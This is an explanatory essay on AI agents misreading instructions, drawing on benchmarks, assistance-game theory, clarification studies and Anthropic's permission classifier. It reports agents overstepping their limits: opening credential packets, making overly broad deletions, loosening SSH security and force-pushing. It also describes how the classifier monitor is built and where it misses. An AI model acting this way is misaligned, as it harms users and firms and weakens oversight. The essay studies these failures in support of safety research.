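The success rate of zero may be unfair to the agent, which never saw the rule it broke. In the full version of the meeting task, the instruction forbids the agent to open protected profiles or "validation packets", and the description of the packet tool warns that the tool exposes credentials and isn't needed. In the version with missing constraints, Huang and colleagues removed the ban and the warning, and added a sentence telling the agent to use any readiness or validation material that looks useful.

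An agent that opens the packet is then doing what the instruction suggests. A new employee given the same note would probably open it too, and few people would blame them. Even the ambiguous version is somewhat misleading, because it forbids retrieving clearly secret material but describes the packet as something the agent needs to complete the submission.

The grading makes more sense as a measure of what happens to the user. The agent exposes the credentials whether or not it deserves blame, and real firms have many rules that aren't in any tool's description. The zero shows that agents break limits they have no sign of, especially when the instruction misleads them, but it is weak evidence of whether they can work out a limit from the situation.

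Tests can also err in the other direction. Qu and colleagues, who measured out-of-scope actions by coding agents, argue that a prompt that spells out every limit tests only whether the agent can read. In 76 tasks, they removed the paragraph that stated what the user had consented to. In the Claude Code harness, the rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a broader set of tasks, where the researchers also varied such things as the prompt's style and the folder's contents, the difference with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

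Their tasks are fairer than the meeting task in one respect, because an agent can always finish without crossing a limit and the situation often reveals what the limit is. For example, a file in an untidy folder turns out to hold the only copy of a firm's passwords. A fair test of inference needs evidence like this, which a careful person could find and understand without being told the rule.

### Requirements the user does not know about

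Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, built a benchmark called TiGanEval in which such evidence always exists. They also chose a harder problem, in which the user doesn't know the missing information rather than having forgotten to mention it.

In the main example, the checkout page of an online shop keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that most payments that time out have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. A simple retry would charge those customers twice, even though the request sounds sensible.

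Liu and colleagues separate three sets of requirements:

- R = {r₁, …, rₙ} is the set of true requirements. Each rᵢ is a test that gives 1 if the finished project x passes and 0 if it fails.
- R̃ is the set of stated requirements, which reflect the user's own partial and possibly mistaken understanding.
- R̂ is the set of inferred requirements, the agent's working estimate of R.

The outcome is the product U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x), which is 1 only if the project passes every test. In a simplified version of the shop, r₁ tests whether the checkout recovers from a timeout, and r₂ tests whether it charges each order exactly once. The owner has stated only r₁. An agent that follows the instruction literally keeps its estimate R̂ equal to R̃, so it delivers a working retry with r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0 and U = 0. An agent that reads the logs can add r₂ to its estimate and reach U = 1 while the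 owner's understanding is still incomplete. Liu and colleagues call this "outcome alignment".

The agent can also learn the missing requirement from the owner, who gives a better instruction after hearing from angry customers. This eventually works, but only after the harm has happened.

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The first instruction covers none of these requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. Human reviewers checked that each project contained enough evidence to work out every requirement. The agent has up to four attempts. After each failed attempt, a language model playing the user describes a problem that someone noticed when using the result.

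The eight frontier models met all five requirements in 60.9% to 82.8% of tasks when they had a full specification. Their first-attempt success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9%, and the best model, MiMo-v2.6-Pro, reached only 28.1%. A task counts as a failure if the model misses even one requirement. The share of requirements that MiMo-v2.6-Pro met fell less steeply, from 94.1% to 69.4%.

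Models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when prompted to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate the project than when prompted to treat the instruction as complete. However, the second prompt forbade them to infer anything, which an ordinary prompt does not do, so a user who switched from an ordinary prompt to the first one would probably gain less.

Planning first did not help any of the three models Liu and colleagues tested it on. In their plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a plan, then carries it out. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate stayed at 3.1%, while Kimi-K3's fell from 21.9% to 17.2% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 25.0% to 21.9%. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then followed a plan that covered only part of the task.

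Feedback from the simulated user helped more. After four attempts, success rates ranged from 23.4% to 62.5%, still below what each model achieved with the full specification. Agents often fixed the particular fault the user reported but not the broken rule behind it.

In TiGanEval, models that looked for unstated requirements found some of them, which suggests that Raghavan and Schneier (2026) go too far in *AIs as Modern Genies* when they write that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request. But the models were bad at using what they found. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and judged that the agent had mishandled the evidence in 72. In 25, the agent made up its own rule instead of using one that the project documented. In 21, a test that the agent had run printed the violation, and the agent never fixed it.

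Agents also did worse when they had to learn about a requirement by reading rather than from an error. Given the partial instruction, frontier models reached 56% to 81% of their full-information score on the software tasks. They reached only 30% to 66% on the research tasks, where a bad choice of range or control group doesn't cause an error message.

Incomplete first instructions are common outside the benchmark too. Liu and colleagues had people read 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, and found that 56% of the first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The readers judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, and that the other 48% had to come from the user. They counted errors and results that appeared during the work as evidence, so the agent may not have been able to infer all of the 52% at the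 start.

An agent that does well on TiGanEval goes beyond its instruction, which is also what an overeager agent does. An agent can do well without being overeager if it infers freely what the finished work must satisfy but stays strict about which systems it may change. Adding a check against double charges changes only the checkout code that the owner asked the agent to work on. Refunding customers the shop has already charged twice might also be welcome, but it moves money without the owner's consent.

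### Serious harm from harmless requests

The failures in TiGanEval mostly produce inadequate work. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked instead for unsafe actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They count an action only if it is unsafe, departs from what the user intended and follows from a harmless request in a harmless environment. They exclude slips, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save".

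In one example, a user wants to set up an account with limited access to a computer, which involves the settings for SSH, a standard way of logging in remotely. After a small change in the wording, the agent turned on password logins for the whole system instead of for the one account. This made every account on the machine easier to attack, which is roughly the opposite of what a user asking for limited access wants.

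The researchers found such cases with an automated search. A language model reads an ordinary task, proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models check that the new wording is still realistic and contains no request for the harm. The agent then attempts the task. If no harm occurs, the first model reviews the run and tries another wording, up to ten times.

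On tasks involving the operating system, the search produced harm from 72.5% of its starting points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.0% with Claude Opus 4.5. On tasks that used several applications, the figures were 60.8% and 86.7%. Everyday users would encounter such harm far less often, because the search was looking for harmful cases. Human reviewers confirmed only 79.5% of the cases they checked. The two models' figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested Opus on a smaller, differently selected sample.

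For Haiku, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. A safe result on one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that another will be safe, even when both are natural ways to ask for the same thing. Other models have the same problem. Jones and colleagues gave seven other agents 117 harmful wordings that people had verified, three times each. Between 35.0% and 53.8% of the wordings led to unsafe behaviour at least once. Recurring triggers included vague requests to clean something up, which led to overly broad deletions.

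*SNARE* (2026) tested four coding agents with five models each and found a 19.51% rate of unauthorised actions on harmless tasks. The scenarios contain more temptations than a normal day's work because they had to pass checks that they could separate cautious agents from careless ones, so the figure does not mean that agents overstep in one in five ordinary jobs.

### The Genie coefficient

These benchmarks all define misreading differently, so it is hard to tell whether one agent understands its users better than another. Schneier and Raghavan propose a common measure, the Genie coefficient, which would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality.

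Agents that mishandle a request can be compared to two kinds of genie. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who gave King Midas his golden touch, grants the literal wish but not what the user wanted, such as a coffee plantation for someone who asked for coffee. A "golem" genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague, achieves the right thing but harms everything around it. For example, an agent told to buy a concert ticket might pose as millions of buyers to get ahead in the online queue.

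These correspond to reading too literally and doing more than the user authorised. Acting on the wrong target fits less well, because Schneier and Raghavan say that an agent that delivers the second quarter's figures when asked for the third's has simply failed and is not a genie. By that standard, the agent that cancelled the job with the most similar name might not be a genie either. An agent could therefore have a low Genie coefficient and still make many of the errors that Ji and colleagues found.

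The proposal sets out principles for scoring but has no formula yet. Each task should contain a tempting choice that satisfies the literal request but that a reasonable person would reject. Evaluators should score the two kinds of genie separately and together, judge an agent by its worst behaviour rather than its best, and run the same model in harnesses that give it different amounts of freedom. They should also measure whether the agent does its job, because otherwise it could earn a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

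Each failure should be weighted by the harm it would cause. Suppose one agent misreads 20 out of 100 requests, each with a harm of 1, and another misreads only two, with harms of 1 and 1,000. The second agent fails less often, but its total harm is 1,001, compared with 20 for the first. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be difficult to choose because someone has to decide, for example, how many wrong coffee orders are as bad as one lost database.

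A bigger difficulty is the standard for passing, which is whether the agent does what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Schneier and Raghavan accept that this requires human judgment. One reader of the essay suggested bringing back "the man on the Clapham omnibus", the imaginary ordinary person whom English courts use to decide what is reasonable. In a later essay, Raghavan and Schneier cite juries as proof that people can make such judgments. But a jury decides one case after hearing both sides, whereas a benchmark fixes the right answer in advance for every user and firm. If misunderstandings grow with differences in culture and background, as Schneier and Raghavan say, then graders from different backgrounds will also disagree about what a request reasonably meant.

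The standard matters more because they want to use it to assign responsibility. They write that if an agent betrays the reasonable meaning of an instruction, the AI is responsible for the misbehaviour, not the user. Another reader objected that people who choose a tool they know to be unreliable should answer for the results, much as a construction company would if it built a bridge with steel that often fails.

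EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a newsletter essay written in reply, argues that nobody can build a safety control that depends on a model knowing what is reasonable. It proposes monitoring what an agent does at the edge of its authority and counting how often it takes on consequential new powers without seeking approval, such as by using a password it happened to find. This is easier to observe than intent, because a system can log which credentials and tools an agent uses. However, it would miss the office agent that misunderstands "old", because that agent deletes the wrong accounts with permissions it already has. The essay also acknowledges that harmless decisions are hard to separate from consequential ones, so the method still requires some judgment about what is reasonable.

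People can agree on the clear cases. When Qu and colleagues had 50 of their runs regraded by hand, the new grades differed from those of their fixed rules in only one category, where the rule was faulty. But they had chosen scenarios with limits that they could list in advance, and destroying the only copy of a firm's passwords is unreasonable by almost any standard. A manager, the firm's lawyer and the auditor could reasonably disagree about whether "old customer records" includes an account that closed eight years ago with an invoice still unpaid.

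## How agents can ask, infer and be stopped before acting on a misreading

People in the same firm can disagree about what "old customer records" means, so the agent should sometimes ask the manager. It needs a way to decide when a question is worth the interruption, because an agent that asks about everything saves nobody any work.

### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the probability that the agent has misread an instruction, L the loss if it acts on the misreading, and c the loss from asking a question. The agent should ask when p × L is greater than c.

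Suppose the office agent is 90% sure that "old" means accounts that closed more than seven years ago. If it is wrong, someone will spend 200 minutes restoring records and apologising to customers. The expected loss from going ahead is 10% of 200, or 20 minutes, so a question that takes the manager two minutes is worth asking. But if the database keeps deleted rows and someone can restore them in five minutes, the expected loss is only half a minute, and the agent should go ahead. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, but the break-even probability c/L is 1% when the mistake takes 200 minutes to fix and 40% when it takes five.

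*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ideal and lists three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts someone, it holds up the work until they reply, and too many questions erode their confidence in the agent. Even a two-minute question can hold up the work until three o'clock if the manager is in meetings until then.

The rule assumes that the answer will make the request clear. If only a fraction a of questions get a useful answer, the agent should ask when p × a × L is greater than c. The agent should also look first for evidence that is easy to get, since last year's audit emails might show what "old" means without taking any of the manager's time.

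The agent has to estimate p and L itself, which is the harder problem. An agent that has overlooked the second meaning of "old" will estimate p as near zero and never ask. Agents also seem to neglect L, since Ji and colleagues found that agents acted about as often on shared systems as on contained ones.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

The rule rests on a more general theory, in which an instruction is evidence of what a person wants rather than a complete statement of it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, which later papers call an assistance game.

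The human and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ representing what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible value of θ, and the human knows this prior too. At each step, both choose an action and see what the other did. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

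In their example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each item, worth 1.00. But the robot would interpret two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that both matter about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the human's own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

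The paper proves three theorems:

- The game reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot observe θ. As a result, an optimal robot needs to track only the current state of the world and its belief about θ, not the whole history.
- If the human first demonstrates and the robot then works alone, the robot should act as though θ equalled the average of its belief.
- In some games, the human should not demonstrate the task in the way that would be best without a robot watching, as in the example with the staples.

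The same example shows how to calculate the value of asking a question. If the robot has seen no demonstration and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, its best choice is to make 50 of each, worth 50. If it could ask for θ first, it would earn about 67.8 on average, so it should ask unless doing so would lose it more than 17.8. This is the same rule for asking as before, except that the loss from guessing is now calculated from the model.

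Several assumptions fail for an office agent. People often don't know θ, like the shop owner who asked for a payment retry without knowing the first payments had gone through. An office also has more than one human, and the manager and the firm's lawyer may want different things. The best pair of strategies requires both players to coordinate in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming the human is "clearly infeasible in reality".

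Assistance games are also very hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier work used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possibilities for what the human wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning in these games still takes too much computation to do while a robot is running, and it gives exact solutions only for a class of problems in which one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the human and the assistant learn over repeated rounds. It proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee results approaching more than about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best joint strategy's reward, assuming that two classes of computational problems are different, as most researchers believe. This is a worst-case limit, so particular games may be easier.

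*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to a written goal. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it in places with only grass and dirt, and her goal doesn't mention lava because she never thought of it. When the robot later comes across lava, it will drive straight through if it follows the goal literally.

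They propose instead that the robot use Bayes' rule to infer which true goals could have led Alice to write what she wrote. They assume that the probability of her choosing a particular stated goal, given her true goal, is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated goal produces in the places Alice had in mind, and β is how good she is at writing goals.

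With no lava in Alice's tests, V is the same whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it. Her stated goal therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before, and a cautious robot goes around it. In grid-world experiments, robots that combined this inference with risk-averse planning avoided the lava. The paper also proves that adding a constant to the features that describe the world doesn't change the inference, but this doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

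An office agent can also meet a case that its instructions didn't anticipate. When the manager typed "old customer records", they were probably picturing closed accounts with nothing owing. The instruction is good evidence of what the manager wants for those accounts but almost none for an old account with an unpaid invoice, so the agent should be wary when it finds one.

To reason this way, however, the agent has to know what the manager was picturing. Alice's robot can know where she tested it, but nobody writes down what the manager pictured. An agent with broad reach would also get little done if it avoided everything the user didn't think about, because nearly every task will involve something like that. It would again have to decide which surprises justify a question.

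### How often agents ask

Today's agents don't solve these games. Researchers have to test whether a language model asks questions at the right time, and in most experiments it asks too few.

In AM-BENCH, Huang and colleagues made the goal, context or constraints of a task ambiguous or removed them, and also counted how often agents asked the user for information or permission. Across the six kinds of unclear instruction, agents in three of the four harnesses asked in an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of runs, while agents in the fourth, NullClaw, asked in 26.6%. All four harnesses used the same models, so a harness can have a large effect on whether an agent asks. But this evidence comes from one unusual harness, and among the other three, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness.

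Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result from runs with the same task, model and harness but full instructions.

| What was unclear | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated gain in success (points) | Share of fixable failures in which the agent asked |
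|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 6.6 | 12.7% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 24.1 | 37.0% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 6.6 | 13.2% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 9.6 | 16.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 3.1 | 7.0% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 3.2 | 4.2% |

Here, a failure is "fixable" if full instructions would probably have prevented it. Almost all the gains come from completing work that was left unfinished. When the instructions lacked a goal, answers would have nearly tripled the success rate, from 12.5% to 36.6%. When they lacked constraints, success would have risen only from zero to 3.2%, and more than 90% of runs would still have broken a limit.

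Agents rarely asked about missing constraints, though the answers would have helped. In the few runs where an agent did ask, the estimated success rate was 64.8%. An agent without a goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but an agent that doesn't know about a ban can finish the task without noticing that anything is missing.

Even the small gain for constraints is probably overestimated. The method assumes that any question recovers all the missing information, so a question about a file format would also reveal that the agent must not open the credentials.

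Agents that get stuck don't always ask for information. With one model and harness, 112 runs with a missing goal ended with the task unfinished and no limit broken. The agent asked for information in 55 of them but not in the other 57.

Pu and colleagues tested what happens when a simulated user answers agents' questions. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete tasks, and gave agents running on five models from 2025 a tool for asking the user questions. Agents asked questions in anywhere from 0% of attempts, for Gemini 3 Flash on code repairs, to 97%, for GPT-5.2 on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with many tools.

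Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all of the original MCP-Atlas tasks. On the incomplete versions, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of tasks without the question tool and 78% with it. On simulated office work, the gains were only about four to seven percentage points. On code repairs, the tool raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked questions in 11% of attempts, stayed at 79%.

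Agents recovered missing constraints well in this study. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 gained 40.8 points on tasks that lacked one. However, Pu and colleagues mostly use "constraint" to mean a threshold or filter, such as what counts as a "top" customer. An agent can see that it needs a definition of "top" to produce the list, but it has no similar reason to notice a missing ban.

They also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was, and it asked fewer questions when the user was busier. When the user was waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score on parts of tasks rose by 25.6 points compared with having no question tool. When the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and the score rose by 16.7 points. It also asked more when the missing information mattered more. It averaged 0.99 questions per attempt with a waiting user on tasks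 that always failed without the information, compared with 0.22 with a busy user on tasks it could work out alone.

An instruction that omits a detail can be safer than one that states it vaguely. Pu and colleagues found that phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while agents sometimes noticed more easily that a detail was missing altogether. "Old customer records" is closer to a vague detail than a missing one.

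An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the time period or a technical term from research questions, then gave the questions to three agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. Most often, the agents gave no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and wrote the report anyway.

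The reports answered the original question less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so checking the sources wouldn't reveal the problem. In three of four conditions, quality fell further when the agent had stated an assumption than when it had noticed nothing. Agents may notice only the more serious gaps, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. An assumption stated in a finished report lets the reader see what went wrong, but only after the work is done. If an agent states an assumption just before deleting something and doesn't wait for a reply, the statement is much less useful.

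### Questions people can answer, while the answer still helps

A question is wasted if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing information from 500 software bug reports and having models ask about what was missing. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer.

Users can usually answer questions about things they can see or do. They can share a stack trace, the list of program steps that a crash prints out, but they can't give the middleware execution order, because that is inside the program. An agent can ask the office manager whether to keep accounts with unpaid invoices, but asking which table the billing software reads probably won't help.

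Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. If the same share applied to the office agent, the expected benefit of its question would fall from 20 minutes to 7.4 minutes, which is still worth two minutes of the manager's time. Asking more questions didn't reliably help, because success levelled off while the share of answerable questions fell.

The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about useful things that users were likely to know:

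| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, with the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, and they conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. Their figures make this less certain. An early version of CLARITI had a slightly higher share of answerable questions than the final one (38.2% compared with 37.3%), but the agent fixed only 24.2% of faults with its help. That early version asked half as many questions, and they may have been less useful. The user in all these tests was also simulated and had the original report, whereas a real person may know more than they wrote down or have forgotten some of it.

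Agents also vary in how much conversation they need to obtain missing details. In *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), GPT5-Coder needed an average of 1.5 turns of dialogue and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4, so users spend longer resolving the same uncertainty with one agent than with the other.

The timing of an answer matters too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) turned off the agent's question tool and supplied the missing information themselves, at points from 10% to 90% of the way through a run, so the agent didn't control when it received an answer. They did more than 6,000 runs in total, using 84 of the incomplete tasks that Pu and colleagues had built.

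They reason that an answer loses value as the agent does more irreversible work that depends on the missing information. An answer about the goal should lose value quickly because a missing goal affects almost everything the agent does, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use the data.

The MCP-Atlas results for goals fit this well. Agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 80% of tasks when they had full instructions from the start, and on 40% when they never learned the goal. When they learned it 10% of the way through, they succeeded on 78%, falling to 50% at the 30% point and 39% at the 70% point. These runs were only 6 to 20 actions long, so the 10% point was the first or second action. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more slowly, but agents that received it at the 90% point did worse than agents that never received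 it (25% compared with 33%).

In the same study's code repairs, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. This contradicts the abstract, which generalises the result above into a warning that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Late answers may have kept more of their value in these tasks because code is easy to rewrite. On the simulated office tasks, agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made no clear difference. The evidence for the steep fall for goals therefore comes from 18 combinations of task and model in one benchmark.

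The safer conclusion is that an agent should clarify the goal before it starts, and that a late question is still worth asking if the agent can redo the work. Left to themselves, the agents in the study didn't clarify the goal before starting. Each ran 100 sessions on the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 of them, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

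### Checking each action before it runs

An agent that doesn't detect that it has misread an instruction won't ask for clarification, so something else has to stop it. Anthropic's safety feature for its coding agent includes a permission classifier, a second language model that decides whether an action may go ahead.

Most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read files, run searches, and edit files in the user's project without a check, because the user can review those edits later. Other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to the classifier first.

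The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, for example by insisting that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool results, mainly to keep out instructions that an attacker may have planted in them. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

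Without tool results, the classifier can miss some errors. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. In the office example, it would receive the manager's instruction and the deletion command, but not the query result showing that some of the accounts have unpaid invoices. It is therefore better at detecting that the manager never approved a mass deletion than that the agent picked the wrong accounts.

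The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
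| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first one stopped, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. A false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the system tells the agent why it refused the action and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a run of 100 actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, if they occur independently. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system consults the user.

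The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and the classifier may do worse on those that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

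So the classifier, like the agent, has to work out how much a short, casual instruction allows, and a list of dangerous commands doesn't settle that. Its one advantage is that it isn't trying to finish the task.

### What people catch when they approve actions

Coding agents traditionally ask a person to approve each risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents evidence that this doesn't work well in practice, even though users know what they meant and so should be better judges than a classifier.

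The main evidence is an experiment from August 2026 with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that it had allowed.

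People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them. Some users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The design also leaves several things open:

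- The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Someone whose own customer database is at risk may read more carefully.
- The command was clearly dangerous, so the experiment shows whether people notice an obvious threat. The classifier's known weakness is in judging consent, where the user should have an advantage.
- The experiment measured how many dangerous commands each side caught, not how many harmless ones it blocked. The classifier's false alarm rate comes from a separate test.

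Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall.

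Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of individual requests, although it gave the figure as 93% in its earlier account of the classifier. A careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention, because refusing was always the right answer.

However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, and they correct it far more often this way than through individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

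A plan also makes a misreading easier to catch. The office manager may not be able to judge a database command, but would probably object to "I will delete all customers who have bought nothing for two years". The manager can object before the agent has changed anything, when an answer about the goal is most useful, and two minutes of reading covers the whole job instead of one step. It matters that a person reads the plan, since just having the agent write one didn't improve results in TiGanEval.

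An agent's individual actions still need checking after someone approves its plan, because the agent can depart from the plan or interpret it too broadly. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent for read-only access to billing data. A plan to "set up billing access" would have sounded fine, and the classifier stopped the agent only when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

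## How an early mistake spreads through a run and beyond it

A check on each action would probably have missed the office agent's choice of the wrong table. Picking "customers_old" changes nothing in the database, and the deletion that follows is the kind of action the manager asked for. The amount of harm depends on whether the agent discovers the mistake in time.

### The simple model and its two assumptions

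Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then completes a t-step task with probability pᵗ. Its 50% horizon, H, is the number of steps at which its chance of success falls to one half. Solving p^H = 0.5 gives H = ln(0.5)/ln(p). An agent that is 99% accurate per step succeeds in 37% of 100-step tasks and has a horizon of 69 steps.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models produce text one piece at a time). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693, so a gain that looks tiny on a single-step test can make far longer jobs possible.

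In this model, errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and the agent never corrects one. Real agents do correct some errors, which makes long tasks easier than the formula predicts. But one error can also lead to others, and this makes long tasks harder than predicted.

Agents correct many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents or worked across several applications. The agents fixed 725 of them without outside help, typically within two or three steps. In one run, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and got back to the airline's site three steps later.

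If an agent fixes a fraction r of its errors before they do damage, its effective accuracy per step rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). If p is 99% and r is 50%, the effective accuracy is 99.5% and the horizon doubles to 138 steps.

Fixing only some of the errors in a run may not help much. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 20.6% of those in which they fixed none, and 18.0% of those in which they fixed some. Hard tasks probably cause both more unfixed errors and more failures, so these figures don't show how much fixing an error improves the chance of success. But they are consistent with the idea that one uncorrected error is often enough to make a task fail.

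### Self-conditioning

To test whether errors are independent, Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the prompt gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. With reasoning switched off, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs.

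The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Starting from a wrong total therefore did not count against the model, but its accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected than small ones.

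Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. One likely cause is that models are trained to continue a text in the most plausible way, and the most plausible continuation of a record full of errors is more errors.

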